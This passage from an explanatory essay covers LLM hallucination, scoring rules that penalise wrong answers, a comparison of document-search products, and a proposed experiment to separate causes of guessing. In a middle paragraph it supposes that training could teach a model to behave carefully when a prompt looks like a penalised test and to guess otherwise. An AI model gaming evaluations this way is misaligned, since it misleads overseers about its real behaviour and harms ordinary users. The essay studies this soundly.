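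The training also included prompts with no scoring rule and always rewarded an answer to them, so the model became nearly 7 percentage points less likely to abstain when no rule was stated. A developer who trains a model to be careful only when it sees a threshold could make it worse for ordinary users, who almost never state one. Scoring the prompts that state no rule with a moderate penalty as well would be safer.

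*Why RAGs Hallucinate* comes closer to ordinary use, because the researchers scored three commercial document-search products with L = 4 without telling them. They asked each product 1,000 questions, three times each. The supplied documents did not contain the answers to 18 questions, and the researchers counted any answer to those as an error, even a correct one, because customers buy these products to get answers from their own documents.

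| Product | Right | Abstained | Score with L = 4 | Answered when the documents had no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.86 | 22% |
| Google (Gemini) | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.79 | 98% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.77 | 17% |

When the products answered, they were right 97% to 98% of the time. They differed mainly in whether they answered questions they should have declined. When the documents had no answer, Google's product still answered 53 of 54 times, even though it had instructions for declining, and 20 of those answers were false. The CustomGPT.ai product declined most often, although it never received those instructions because its platform had no place for them.

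OpenAI's product comes first at every penalty from 1 to 9. At a penalty of 1, though, it leads only because of the special rule for the 18 questions. If correct answers to those questions counted as correct, Google's product would be slightly ahead. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product has the lowest score at a penalty of 4. Based on their figures, CustomGPT.ai's product would overtake Google's at a penalty between 5 and 6.

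The study shows that products with similar accuracy can behave very differently when no penalty is mentioned. It can't show how far good behaviour in a test carries over, because the researchers didn't also test the products with the rule stated. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models with and without the rule stated, and some scored much better with it stated.

Training might also teach a model to give whatever answers its grader rewards. Such a model might abstain when a prompt looks like a test that penalizes wrong answers and guess when the prompt looks like a customer's message. Some researchers did something similar when they printed confidence intervals to satisfy an editor but ignored them in their conclusions.

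### Are the scores really to blame?

Some researchers think that hallucinations have deeper causes than scoring. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, offer a proof that every model must hallucinate. They number all possible models and all possible questions, then imagine a world in which the true answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. In that world, every model is wrong at least once.

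Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This is a good reply, because the proof counts any response other than the true answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". The proof shows that no model can answer everything correctly, not that a model must state falsehoods. Mohsin and colleagues themselves list scoring that rewards confident guesses as one of four sources of hallucination, along with these limits, faulty training data and the randomness that makes creative writing possible.

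A more practical objection, and a harder one to answer, is that a model can abstain at the right moments only if it can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Moon measured this in 12 versions of small open models by asking each one whether its own answer was right, correcting the replies for overconfidence, and having a program apply the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this method achieved about 39% of the gain over never answering that a perfect choice of which questions to answer would have brought. At 75%, it achieved only 10%. Changing the score can't recover the rest unless training also improves the model's judgement of its own answers.

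Another objection is that companies have already reduced hallucinations without waiting for benchmarks to change. Ravikumar accepts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have taught their models to abstain more. He replies that training for reasoning has the opposite effect, citing a study in which it made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, though this figure comes from only two pairs of models. He says he would withdraw his claim that reform is necessary if a company got errors below 10% on a suitable abstention test without any change in scoring.

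The objection has some merit. In autumn 2026, hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience ranged from 4% to 59% among leading models, though the companies that made them faced the same leaderboards. Scoring may encourage guessing, but it doesn't determine how much a company's models guess.

Users may also prefer confident answers. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of responses, and Mohamadi and colleagues point out that this training can treat an abstention as unhelpful. If users do prefer confidence, a company could have commercial reasons to keep its models guessing even after every benchmark had changed, much as The Weather Channel avoided forecasts of 50%. But people also dislike invented facts once they notice them, as the lawyers in Harvey's studies did. Ratings probably encourage guessing most when the rater can't easily check the answer.

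Existing results often fit several of these explanations. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of 2025 about penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At that level, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 99%. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues attribute this to training that rewarded any answer over none, but a model with unwarranted 99.5% confidence in every answer would behave the same way.

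Moon's results also suggest that a model may be able to apply a threshold but mostly fail to apply it to its own answers. Two of the larger models he tested, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, took account of the threshold when he gave them the probability that an answer was right. When they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstentions by only about 3 percentage points.

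### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could test these explanations against one another by training copies of one model in four ways. Half the copies would earn a reward only for right answers, and the other half would also lose points for wrong ones. Within each half, only some copies would also train on users' ratings. Each combination would need several runs, because whether a run collapses can depend on chance.

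All the copies would then answer the same new questions in two settings. In one, the prompt would state the penalty. In the other, the prompt would be an ordinary request with no sign of a test. Afterwards, the researchers would ask each copy how likely each of its answers was to be right.

| Main cause of guessing | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Scores that don't penalise errors | Copies trained with a penalty give fewer wrong answers in both settings, with or without ratings |
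| Users' taste for confidence | Copies trained on ratings guess more, even if they also trained with a penalty |
| Poor self-knowledge | Stated probabilities barely separate right answers from wrong ones, so a penalty removes both at similar rates |
| Learning the test | Copies trained with a penalty guess less only when the prompt states it |

More than one of these results could appear at once, and the sizes of the differences would show which cause matters most. A university could run the experiment on small models. All the runs for *Abstention as an Action*, including those on the larger model, took about 640 hours on a single graphics processor.

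A developer could test whether a new leaderboard changes what companies reward by having two teams choose a release candidate from the same set of trained versions, one by accuracy and the other by a penalised score. It could then count the wrong answers each candidate gives to real customers.
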